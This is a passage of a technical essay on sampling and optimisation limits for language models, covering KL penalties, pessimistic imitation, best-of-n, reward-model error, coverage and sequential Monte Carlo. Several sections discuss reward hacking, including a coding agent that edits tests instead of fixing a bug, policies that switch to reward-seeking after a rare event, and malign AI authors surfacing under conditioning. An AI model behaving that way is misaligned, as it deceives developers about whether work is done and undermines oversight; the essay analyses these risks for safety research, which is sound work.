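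Their first theorem doesn't apply when the reward is bounded, and the programs that check answers in RLVR usually give bounded rewards. But bounding the reward removes only the infinite version of the problem. The one-in-a-million event in the table still reaches a probability of 76% with a reward of just 1.

### When the base model only imitates people we trust

A low KL divergence keeps a policy close to the base model. But often we trust the people whose behaviour the base model learned to imitate, rather than the model itself. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model doesn't guarantee that a policy will behave like those people.

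Suppose trusted engineers never delete the backups, and an imitator deletes them one time in a thousand. The divergence of the engineers from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator scores very well on the usual training objective. But a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the engineers.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that could predict the behaviour, gives each a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights by how well each program has predicted so far.

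For any program that has predicted the humans well and any simple event that has never happened, there is a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then switches to pursuing near-maximal reward. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before the event doesn't change this ratio, because both programs predict it equally well. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives roughly 2^(−Δ) of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour, and a policy can switch to that behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits. The extra code has to specify the reward, the event and the target level of reward, plus a small constant overhead.

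The amount of training data doesn't appear in this bound. More data helps only because the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred becomes more complex, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no one has recorded, despite enormous datasets.

A ratio cap helps here, but it doesn't let us trust the imitator as much as we trusted the humans, who might never have engaged in reward-seeking. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives it a probability of about one in a million, and best-of-1,000 raises that to at most one in a thousand.

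Nobody runs Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. Starting from the pretrained model Mixtral, they used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The same base model played the student, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They limited the total KL divergence over each 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats.

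The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then tends to stay silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget early to establish this pattern, after which the base model itself made further silence likely. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified base model to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

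The experiment is small, and a silent teacher is not a disaster. It also doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that a simple behaviour can require only a small KL divergence from the base model. If a policy within 10 nats of the base model shows some behaviour almost every time, the base model must already show it with a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Best-of-60,000 sampling would be no safer for such a behaviour, because the samples would usually include an example.

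### An imitator that knows when to ask

Cohen and colleagues address this by changing the base distribution. Their pessimistic imitator keeps the hypotheses about the humans' behavior that still have substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a human.

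| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Delete the backups | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.30 |

A parameter α controls which hypotheses the imitator keeps. The imitator ranks them by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the true description of the humans is among the hypotheses and has prior weight w, setting α below δ × w ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator keeps that description at every step.

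As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. Lowering a base probability can only increase the KL divergence, so any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the humans. An action that the humans would never take has a probability of exactly zero, and no policy with a finite divergence can take it. The strict ceiling, which rules out so little in an ordinary softmax model, would rule out real dangers here.

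However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out the hypothesis that matters. The imitator would also need people available to answer its queries, although the chance of a query tends to zero over time. A system that stays this close to human behaviour could not do everything a more capable one could.

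### What conditioning might bring out

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about conditioning than most. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world that infers what kind of situation would have produced what it has read so far and continues the text accordingly. They think careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such a model.

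Their main worry is that the model might predict the output of another AI, possibly a malign one, without the user realising it. Conditioning on an exceptional result makes this more likely. Suppose that 0.1% of the relevant texts have an AI author, and that an AI's text solves some hard problem one time in a thousand while a human's does so one time in a million. About half of the solutions are then by AIs. If one AI in ten is malign and malign AIs are just as good at the problem, malign authors go from 0.01% of all texts to 5% of solutions. The ratio cap still holds, but it provides little protection, because conditioning on a two-in-a-million success allows a 500,000-fold increase in malign authors' share. It is also more plausible now than it was in 2023 that AIs would write many of the solutions, since AI systems have begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

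Another difficulty is that we can condition only on what the model could observe. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. Conditioning on footage that still shows the diamond also selects for worlds in which a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. They propose conditioning on further evidence that makes a trustworthy human author more likely. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing what the model will infer from that evidence.

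*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to best-of-n. A model prompted to write as a good and capable biologist will usually do so, but the best of many samples is more likely to come from an AI pretending to be one. The post argues that a quantilizer is more powerful than its base model only to the extent that it is more dangerous. One reply points out that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than maximisers, which is a weaker requirement than being safer than the base model.

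### Whether best-of-n is safer than reinforcement learning

In an Alignment Forum comment on Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, davidad argued that filtering is safer than reinforcement learning. In human writing, an answer that looks well reasoned is more likely to be true. Filtering chooses among texts in which this connection still holds, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model to look convincing without being right.

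Erik Jenner gave a simple version of the argument with two correlated quantities. If an answer's apparent quality and actual quality are both standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the best-looking of 1,000 answers scores about 3.2 on apparent quality and, on average, 1.6 on actual quality. Training could instead raise the average apparent quality to 3.2 and leave the average actual quality at zero.

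Buck replied that the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the reward-tilted distribution, so there is no general reason to expect worse Goodhart problems than with best-of-n. Jenner's example supports this. Shifting looks alone requires 7.0 nats of KL divergence, while the tilted distribution, which improves both looks and quality, reaches the same score on looks with 5.3. The penalty therefore favours keeping the connection between looks and quality, and davidad's worry applies mainly when the penalty is missing or training falls short of its optimum. Sam Marks gave an example of the latter, in which a model can only shift influence among a few fixed subroutines. Training it to be persuasive may give all the influence to the subroutine that ignores truth. Paul Christiano noted that this happens because such a model can't represent the distribution that filtering would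 produce.

The KL penalty does badly in an example from LawrenceC. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. With a KL penalty, no value of β works well. At β = 10,000, the adversarial sentence still appears about 2% of the time, while the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.08. At β = 1,000, the model almost always produces the adversarial sentence. Clipping rewards at 100 would fix this, but the developer would have to know to do it.

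The experimental evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained a proxy on its labels, then optimised the proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. As Buck reports, the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. LawrenceC adds that reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model in KL divergence to reach the same proxy score.

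That is evidence against best-of-n being inherently safer at a given score. Its advantages are that the ratio cap holds whatever happens in training, and that strong selection takes a lot of compute. LawrenceC observed that reinforcement learning often finds sentences 30 nats or more from what the base model would write, whereas nobody will draw the 10 trillion samples that best-of-n would need to get that far. Best-of-n with that many samples wouldn't be clearly safe either.

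### Whether training still stays near a known-good base

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* notes that game-playing systems in the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score well, and that language models seem to do this less. It illustrates the failure with a device that, asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, blows the building up. One possible reason language models do better is that modern training algorithms limit how much each update changes the policy's probabilities.

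But many of these limits are relative to the latest version of the model, so they don't limit total drift. If each update can raise an output's probability by at most 20%, 76 updates can raise it a million-fold. Some developers also penalise divergence from a fixed reference model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, an early controller adjusted the penalty's weight, β, to keep the divergence near a target, while the current open-instruct code uses a constant β of 0.05.

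Training may stay close to the base model even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that many solutions can solve a new task, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to reach those with low KL divergence from the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. Enough training may overcome this tendency. One commenter in the forum discussion *ProRL is a pretty hard counter* argues that RLVR can instill entirely new behaviour, but that few developers apply enough pressure to do so.

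A reply to the post on KL divergence makes the more troubling argument that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans. A model can write pages of fluent, ordinary reasoning that lead to reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Suppose a coding agent writes 10,000 tokens and decides early on to edit the tests instead of fixing the bug, a choice the base model would make one time in a thousand. Making that choice every time adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, or about 0.0007 nats per token, and the agent can then continue exactly as the base model would have.

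## How the cost of sampling grows as probability falls

If a behaviour has probability p in each independent sample, it takes 1/p samples on average to see it once, but the actual number varies widely. A batch of 1/p samples has about a 37% chance of containing no instance, and it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of at least one. At p = 0.0001, that means 10,000 samples on average and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

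A behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples to find on average, which may be feasible. But p can fall exponentially with the length of a task, which is a bigger problem. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, so a success takes about 38,000 attempts on average. The table gives the average number of attempts per success for other cases.

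| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 38,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 170 | 29,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.5 |

Doubling the length squares the number of attempts needed. A modest improvement in reliability per step therefore helps more than any realistic amount of extra sampling. The figures assume that the model never repairs a mistake, so they overestimate the attempts needed for models that check their own work.

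An average success rate can hide how many samples the hardest prompts need. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.5 on half of a set of prompts and with probability 0.00001 on the other half. Its average success rate is about 25%. If every prompt had that success rate, the model would need about four samples per prompt on average to get a correct answer. In this example, even 100 samples per prompt would solve only about 0.1% of the hard prompts.

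### The cost of reaching a whole distribution

Waiting times apply to behaviours that either happen or don't. A reward-tilted distribution is more complicated, because it changes the probabilities of many outputs by different amounts. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate averages under such a target q with samples from the base distribution p. To estimate the average of some quantity f, it weights each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities:

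estimate = (1/n) × sum over the n samples of f(yᵢ) × q(yᵢ) / p(yᵢ)

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that estimating an average under q by reweighting samples from p takes roughly exp(KL(q ‖ p)) samples. The estimate is accurate with many more samples than this, but it can be badly wrong with many fewer, because the sampler has probably missed the outputs with the largest weights. The result holds if log(q(y)/p(y)) is usually close to its average when y is drawn from q. If it typically varies by s, the required number of samples can differ from exp(KL(q ‖ p)) by a factor of around exp(s), or the exponential of a few times s.

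Conditioning is the simplest case. If the base model's total probability for an event is c, conditioning on the event divides the probability of every remaining output by c. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is then always 1/c, so

KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/c), and exp(KL(q ‖ p)) = 1/c

This is the average waiting time again, and the log ratio does not vary at all.

When the log ratio does vary, the KL divergence can badly understate how many samples are needed. In the earlier example of a KL budget, a policy within 10 nats of the base model raised the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%. Finding that event takes about a million samples from the base model. Exp(10) is only about 22,000, and that many samples have a 2% chance of including the event. The two figures differ because the KL divergence of 10 is an average over a log ratio of 13.5 when the event happens and −1.4 when it doesn't. A developer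 can therefore have a target that is close to the base model in KL divergence and still be unable to sample from it.

It is also hard to notice that a sample is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance of the weighted samples, a common measure of importance sampling's accuracy, is unreliable. A batch that has missed every rare, heavily weighted output contains no large weights, so its variance is misleadingly low.

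### The coverage coefficient

Work on language models more often measures the gap between a good policy q and the base model p with the coverage coefficient:

C = sum over all y of q(y) × q(y) / p(y)

C is the average of the ratio q(y)/p(y) over outputs from the good policy, and a large value means poor coverage. In the earlier theorem example, a policy that always gives the complete proof has C = 10, because the base probability of that proof is 0.10. A policy that always gives the elegant proof has an infinite C. Some papers use the largest value of the ratio instead of its average.

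The coverage coefficient, exp(KL) and the largest ratio all equal 1/c for conditioning, but they can differ widely for other targets. Suppose a text involves 100 yes-or-no choices. On each one, the base model makes the better choice half the time and the good policy makes it 90% of the time. The last column gives the figures for this example, calculated with Chatterjee and Diaconis's formulas for this kind of case.

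| Measure | Conditioning on an event of probability c | 100 choices, improved from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| exp(KL) | 1/c | 10¹⁶ |
| Coverage coefficient | 1/c | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Largest ratio | 1/c | 3 × 10²⁵ |

The coverage coefficient is also the sample size given by a variance-based calculation. For importance sampling, it overestimates the number of samples needed here by a factor of about 300,000. But all three measures grow exponentially with the number of choices, so sampling this target is impractical by any of them.

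### When the checker is sometimes wrong

Sampling also requires a way to identify correct outputs, and a small error rate matters much more when correct outputs are rare. Suppose p = 0.0001, and a verifier accepts every correct output but also accepts one in 1,000 incorrect ones. In ten million samples, it accepts about 1,000 correct outputs and about 10,000 incorrect ones, so only about 9% of the accepted outputs are correct.

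More sampling doesn't help, because right and wrong acceptances grow in proportion. If f is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

For this share to reach one half, f must fall to about p. For it to reach 90%, f must fall to about p/9, or one false acceptance in 90,000 wrong outputs. A second verifier with the same error rate would raise the share from 9% to 99%, but only if its errors were independent of the first's. It would help little if both verifiers accepted the same plausible wrong outputs.

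False rejections are much less harmful than false acceptances. A verifier that never accepts a wrong output but rejects half the right ones doubles the number of samples needed. This is one reason sampling works well for proofs in a formal language, where a checker almost never accepts an invalid step. Passing a handful of tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct, and it gets weaker as correct programs become rarer.

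### Why more samples can make the answer worse

Reward models give scores instead of verdicts, but the same problem arises. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how well any method can do if it can only sample from the base model and score the samples with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true reward on the base model's outputs. This is a natural choice because developers often train reward models on such outputs.

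The trouble is that a reward model can be accurate on typical outputs and badly wrong on rare ones. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits how much its average error can grow when the outputs come from q instead of p:

average error under q ≤ √(C × ε²)

Huang and colleagues prove that this is close to the best anyone can hope for. For any method and any value of C from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case in which the method's average true reward falls short of the good policy's by at least

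¼ × √(C × ε²)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this shortfall is 0.025 when C is 100 and 0.25 when C is 10,000. The bound holds however many samples the method draws. Poor coverage therefore requires a more accurate scorer as well as more computing time.

Best-of-n can do considerably worse than this limit. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the reward model is right about everything else. Its average squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-10 returns one of these worthless outputs 0.1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time, and best-of-30,000 about 95% of the time. (This assumes that no good output gets the same top score.)

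Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound that captures both sides of this trade-off. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most about

C/n + √(n × ε²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output, and the second term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a bad output with a high score. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the total is about 0.11 at n = 100, 0.04 at n = 740 and 0.10 at n = 10,000. The paper also constructs cases in which the shortfall does grow in proportion to √n, up to logarithmic factors, so the second term is not just an artefact of the proof. In practice nobody knows C or ε exactly, and the best n may differ from one prompt to the next.

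### Pessimism about high scores

The difficulty with best-of-n is that n does two jobs. It sets how hard the method searches, and it also sets how far the method can move from the base model, since best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by up to n. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, whose target distribution is

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

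Here r(y) is the reward model's score, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below λ get probability zero. Above λ, the weight rises linearly with the score, not exponentially as in the reward-tilted distribution.

To sample from this target, the algorithm draws n outputs and finds the λ that makes their average weight equal to one. It then draws another n outputs and goes through them in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. It returns the first output it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none.

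With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no weight can exceed 11. The worthless outputs in the example therefore have a total probability of at most 0.11% under the target distribution. Drawing more samples only makes the algorithm match that target more closely. A reward-tilted distribution with the same β could multiply an output's probability by up to exp(10), or about 22,000.

Like the reward-tilted distribution, q exactly maximises the average score minus a penalty. For q, the penalty is β(C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the method's own distribution. Penalising C makes sense because C multiplies the reward model's errors. With the right β, the algorithm's shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Best-of-n cannot always achieve this, even with the best n.

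As the theory predicts, best-of-n's accuracy on GSM8K with an open reward model rose at first and then fell as n increased, while the reward model's scores kept climbing. The pessimistic algorithm's accuracy levelled off instead, but its parameter β still has to be tuned, and the ideal value depends on the same unknown C and ε.

### A different yardstick favours best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favorably because they define success differently. They observe that when a reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, the size of the "true reward" may not mean much. They therefore use the win rate, the chance that a method's response beats a fresh one from the base model, with ties counting as half. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between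 two base-model responses, so rescaling its scores doesn't change the measured error.

By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor in both response quality and number of samples. The pessimistic algorithm can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor. Sriraman and Block add that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method, or needed fewer samples to do as well.

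The two results are consistent because the lower bound on true reward relies on rare outputs of exceptional value, which barely affect the win rate. If there are no ties, a response better than 99% of the base model's responses has a win rate of 99%, and a response better than all of them gains only one more percentage point. The win rate is therefore a reasonable measure of a chatbot's everyday answers but a poor measure of a search for exceptional ones. When every output is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and well-tuned best-of-n is optimal under both. For hard problems with checkable answers, there is little reason to replace best-of-n with a more sophisticated way of choosing among finished answers.

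According to both papers, best-of-n fails when n is too large. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N samples and returning a random one from the top-scoring fraction 1/M. This is the quantilizer from the previous section, with f = 1/M. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, because M alone limits how much the method can raise any output's probability.

### Saving on feedback but not on samples

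Everything so far assumes that a method scores each output it draws. When scoring takes more time or money than generating, as with human experts or slow simulations, it helps to score only selected outputs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count separately how many outputs a learner must generate and how many it must have scored.

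In a simplified model, a list of d numerical features describes each response, and the learner has to find out how much each feature contributes to the reward. An algorithm that only scores what its current policy produces needs more scores as the coverage coefficient grows. Here, that coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the base model. Active exploration, in which the learner seeks out informative responses, removes this dependence. An existing method called XPO needs a number of scores proportional to d², however unlikely the base model is to produce a good response.

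But active exploration cannot avoid the cost of generating the responses. Foster and colleagues prove that, unless a learner has a large share of all possible responses scored, the number it must generate is at least roughly

the smaller of C and exp(1/(2β))

when rewards span a range of 1 and d is large enough. The second quantity appears because a tilt of strength 1/β can only raise probabilities so far. In the worst case behind the proof, one hidden response earns a high reward. The learner can search through an exponentially large space of tuned models for one that often produces that response, or it can draw from the base model about C times until the response turns up. No clever choice of what to score gets around this.

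Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scores, and the amount of sampling it needs grows only polynomially with C. It draws many responses from the base model but gets scores for a pair only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. It then fits a reward model to those scores and uses it to pick further responses.

Training a scorer to replace human grading can save a lot of money. Suppose a correct proof has a probability of one in a million, each attempt costs a cent to generate, and a mathematician charges $100 to grade one. Having the mathematician grade every attempt would cost about $100 million per correct proof. If a few hundred well-chosen grades were enough to train a good scorer, grading would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and generating a million attempts would add $10,000. But for a proof with a probability of one in a trillion, generation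 alone would cost $10 billion.

The lower bound applies to a learner working on a single prompt. Learning from other prompts, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiment, is one of the few ways to avoid it.

Foster and colleagues also argued that methods which explore only by sampling from trained policies could not be efficient in both scores and computation. Their argument assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the new 3-SAT algorithms refuted in October 2026, so the claim is now unproven. The lower bound on sampling doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

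### Coverage one token at a time

A learner that can work on parts of a response may need far fewer samples. Foster and colleagues define token-level coverage as the largest ratio, at any step, of the optimal policy's next-token probability to the base model's. This ratio can be as low as 2 even when the ratio for a whole response of H tokens is at least 2ᴴ, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens.

In the 100-step task from the start of this section, conditioning on a perfect attempt gives a ratio of about 38,000 for the whole attempt but only 1.11 for each step. A sampler that checked each step immediately and redid it until it was right would finish after about 111 steps, instead of making about 38,000 full attempts.

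Foster and colleagues give an algorithm for which the amount of sampling needed depends on token-level coverage instead of the ratio for whole responses. The algorithm must be able to restart from any partial response. It works from the last step to the first, learning how much reward to expect from each partial response. A step can be a single token or something longer, such as a lemma in a proof.

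The result rests on the strong assumption that the optimal policy can be represented by the same kind of simple token-by-token model that the learner uses. Kim and colleagues' puzzle example shows that this assumption can fail. The algorithm is also demanding in other ways, and Foster and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept. It shows that computation need not grow exponentially with length when partial outputs carry enough information about how they will end. Sequential Monte Carlo also relies on partial outputs being informative in this way.

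### Why pretraining tends to give good coverage

The number of samples needed depends on the model's coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary pretraining produces good coverage, and does so more reliably than its loss (the average negative log-probability per token) would suggest.

They use a finer measure than the coverage coefficient. The coverage profile at N is the chance that a response drawn from the data is at least N times less likely under the model:

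Cov(N) = probability, for y drawn from the data, that p_data(y) / p_model(y) ≥ N

If the data usually contain a good answer, this is roughly how often best-of-n fails when n is around N.

The loss tracks the average of the log ratio, while the coverage profile describes how often the ratio is very large. Suppose model A makes almost every response in the data three times too rare, while model B gives 99% of them the right probability but makes the other 1% rarer by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A's average log ratio is 1.1 nats and B's is about 0.5, so B has the lower loss. But a few samples from A make up for its errors, while no feasible number of samples from B will recover the responses it has made so rare. If that 1% contains the hard proofs, A is the better base model for a mathematician.

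Chen and colleagues found this mismatch when they trained small models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence from the data fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did when N was large. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one to sample from.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage. For N of at least e,

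Cov(N) ≤ KL(p_data ‖ p_model) / (log N − 1)

but the KL divergence here is for whole responses and usually grows with their length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token response has a divergence of 20 nats. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, this formula would then require e²⁰¹ samples, which is useless as a prediction. In the graph experiments, the divergence did grow in proportion to length, but coverage hardly changed.

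The reason is the logarithm in the training loss. If a model gives a share s of the training examples probabilities at least N times too low, those examples alone add at least s × log N to its average loss, compared with a model that matches the data. Training selects for low loss, so it tends to rule out models that make many examples this improbable. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage therefore improves faster with more data than the loss does, and that part of the remaining error shrinks further as N grows.

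Their main theorem applies to the model that fits the training data best, and it assumes that some model of the chosen type can match the data distribution exactly. For a simplified class of models, they show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, can still give coverage that gets worse with length, and that rescaling its updates fixes this. More importantly for the ceiling, the theorem compares the model with its training data. If the data almost never contain the right kind of answer, good coverage of the data doesn't make that answer likely. The principle is therefore good evidence that models cover the kinds of things people have written often, and weaker evidence that they cover proofs unlike any in the data.

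### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Developers keep replacing their base models with better ones, and the pace appears to have picked up in 2026. In November, Pachocki published the log-perplexity (another name for this loss) of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data for 13 models, all measured on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

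It isn't clear how long this will last. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the sudden fall may be two years of ordinary research arriving at once. This seems plausible for a single company's data. Whatever the cause, the fall is evidence against the idea that pretraining has plateaued, as Raschka (2026) observes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

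Small changes in loss can greatly change the probability of a long text. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats per token, a typical 1,000-token passage becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as probable. But most of that increase may come from better guesses about wording and formatting, which do little to raise the total probability of a correct answer. Success on a hard task depends on the chance of getting each important step right. If a new base model raised that chance from 0.90 to 0.95 in the 100-step task, the average number of attempts would fall from 38,000 to 170. A developer trying to sample a very rare behaviour may therefore do better to wait for the next base model than to pay for the samples.

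The published figures are averages over one kind of text, so they can't show how much any particular task has benefited. They also leave out everything that happens after pretraining, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes in releasing Anthropic's own loss curve. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

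In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose about 52% as fast over time as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that this figure will apply exactly to the leading private models. Even so, two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in how often a single sample succeeds, and therefore in how many samples they need to solve a hard problem.

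## Whether step-by-step sampling can lower the cost

If every draw is a complete output, a behaviour with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear. Much of that computation is used to finish attempts that went wrong early. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model stays on track at each step with probability one half, and an attempt that goes off track never recovers. Then about one complete attempt in a million succeeds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

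Suppose a program can check the work after every step. We start 100 attempts, and after one step about 50 are still on track. We delete the others, copy the survivors until there are 100 again, and take the next step. The search fails only if all 100 go wrong at the same step, which practically never happens. It takes 2,000 steps of generation, compared with about 21 million for sampling complete attempts. With only ten parallel attempts, it would still succeed 98% of the time.

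With a perfect check, redoing each step until it is right takes even less computation, averaging two tries per step, or 40 in all. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for D such steps, complete attempts need D × 2ᴰ calls to the model on average, while redoing each step needs 2D.

Whether we sample complete attempts or one step at a time, the KL divergence from the base model is log 2, or 0.69 nats, per step and 13.9 nats in total. Sampling complete attempts takes exp(13.9), or about a million, tries, while sampling step by step takes exp(0.69), or two, tries for each of the twenty steps. So 1/p is the number of tries needed when drawing whole outputs, and the behaviour may be reachable with much less sampling.

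Step-by-step sampling doesn't help if the check works only on finished attempts. All 100 partial attempts then look equally good until the end, so there is no reason to copy one and delete another, and the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 100 in a million. Botta and colleagues show that no method can avoid this problem in general. In their example, a model writes random bits and then adds a last bit that makes the total odd, unless the earlier bits match a secret string, in which case it makes the total even. Getting an even total requires finding the secret string, and partial outputs give no hint of it, so the search takes exponentially many calls.

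### How sequential Monte Carlo works

Many checks give a score instead of a verdict, and SMC can use either. It keeps N partial outputs, known as particles, and repeats three operations until all of them are complete:

1. **Propose.** Draw a next token for each partial output from a proposal distribution q, which may be the base model or a masked version of it.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each partial output's weight by (p(token) / q(token)) × (ψ(new text) / ψ(old text)), where p is the base model's probability and ψ is a score for partial outputs.
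3. **Resample.** Draw N partial outputs from the current ones in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, then make all the weights equal.

At the last step, the finished output's weight w(y) replaces ψ(new text). Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call ψ a twist function. "Guide" is a plainer word for it.

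The guide does not change the target distribution. Multiplying the factors over a whole output cancels every intermediate ψ and leaves the ordinary importance weight. A poor guide therefore wastes computation, but the results still approach the reweighted distribution as N grows. This fails if the guide gives a score of zero to a partial output that could have succeeded, because SMC then permanently discards it.

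The weights can correct the distortion in the earlier swearing example, where "Honestly" began half the replies under a mask but only 9% under exact conditioning. If SMC uses the mask as its proposal, the weight p/q is 0.1 for the clean word after "Honestly" and 1 for the word after "Thanks". Resampling by these weights brings the share of replies that begin with "Honestly" down to the correct 9%.

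Resampling may make the final outputs very similar, because copies share the same opening. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples only when the weights have become very uneven.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used SMC to impose constraints on language models. This took about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps the most probable partial texts.

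### The ideal guide

The best possible guide scores a partial output by its expected future weight:

ψ*(text so far) = sum over all endings e of p(e | text so far) × w(text so far + e)

For conditioning, the ideal guide is the probability that the base model will go on to produce an acceptable output. In the 20-step task, this probability is 2^−(20−t) after t steps on track and zero once the output goes off track, so checking after every step whether the output is still on track works as well as the ideal guide.

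Anyone who knew ψ* exactly would not need to search at all. They could draw each next token with probability

p(token | text so far) × ψ*(text so far + token) / ψ*(text so far)

These probabilities add up to one, because ψ* for the text so far is the average of ψ* over the possible next tokens. Multiplying the probabilities over a whole output cancels the intermediate scores again and leaves p(y) × w(y) / ψ*(empty text). The score of the empty text is the total Z from the definition of reweighting, so a single pass gives an exact sample from the target, however rare the behaviour was.

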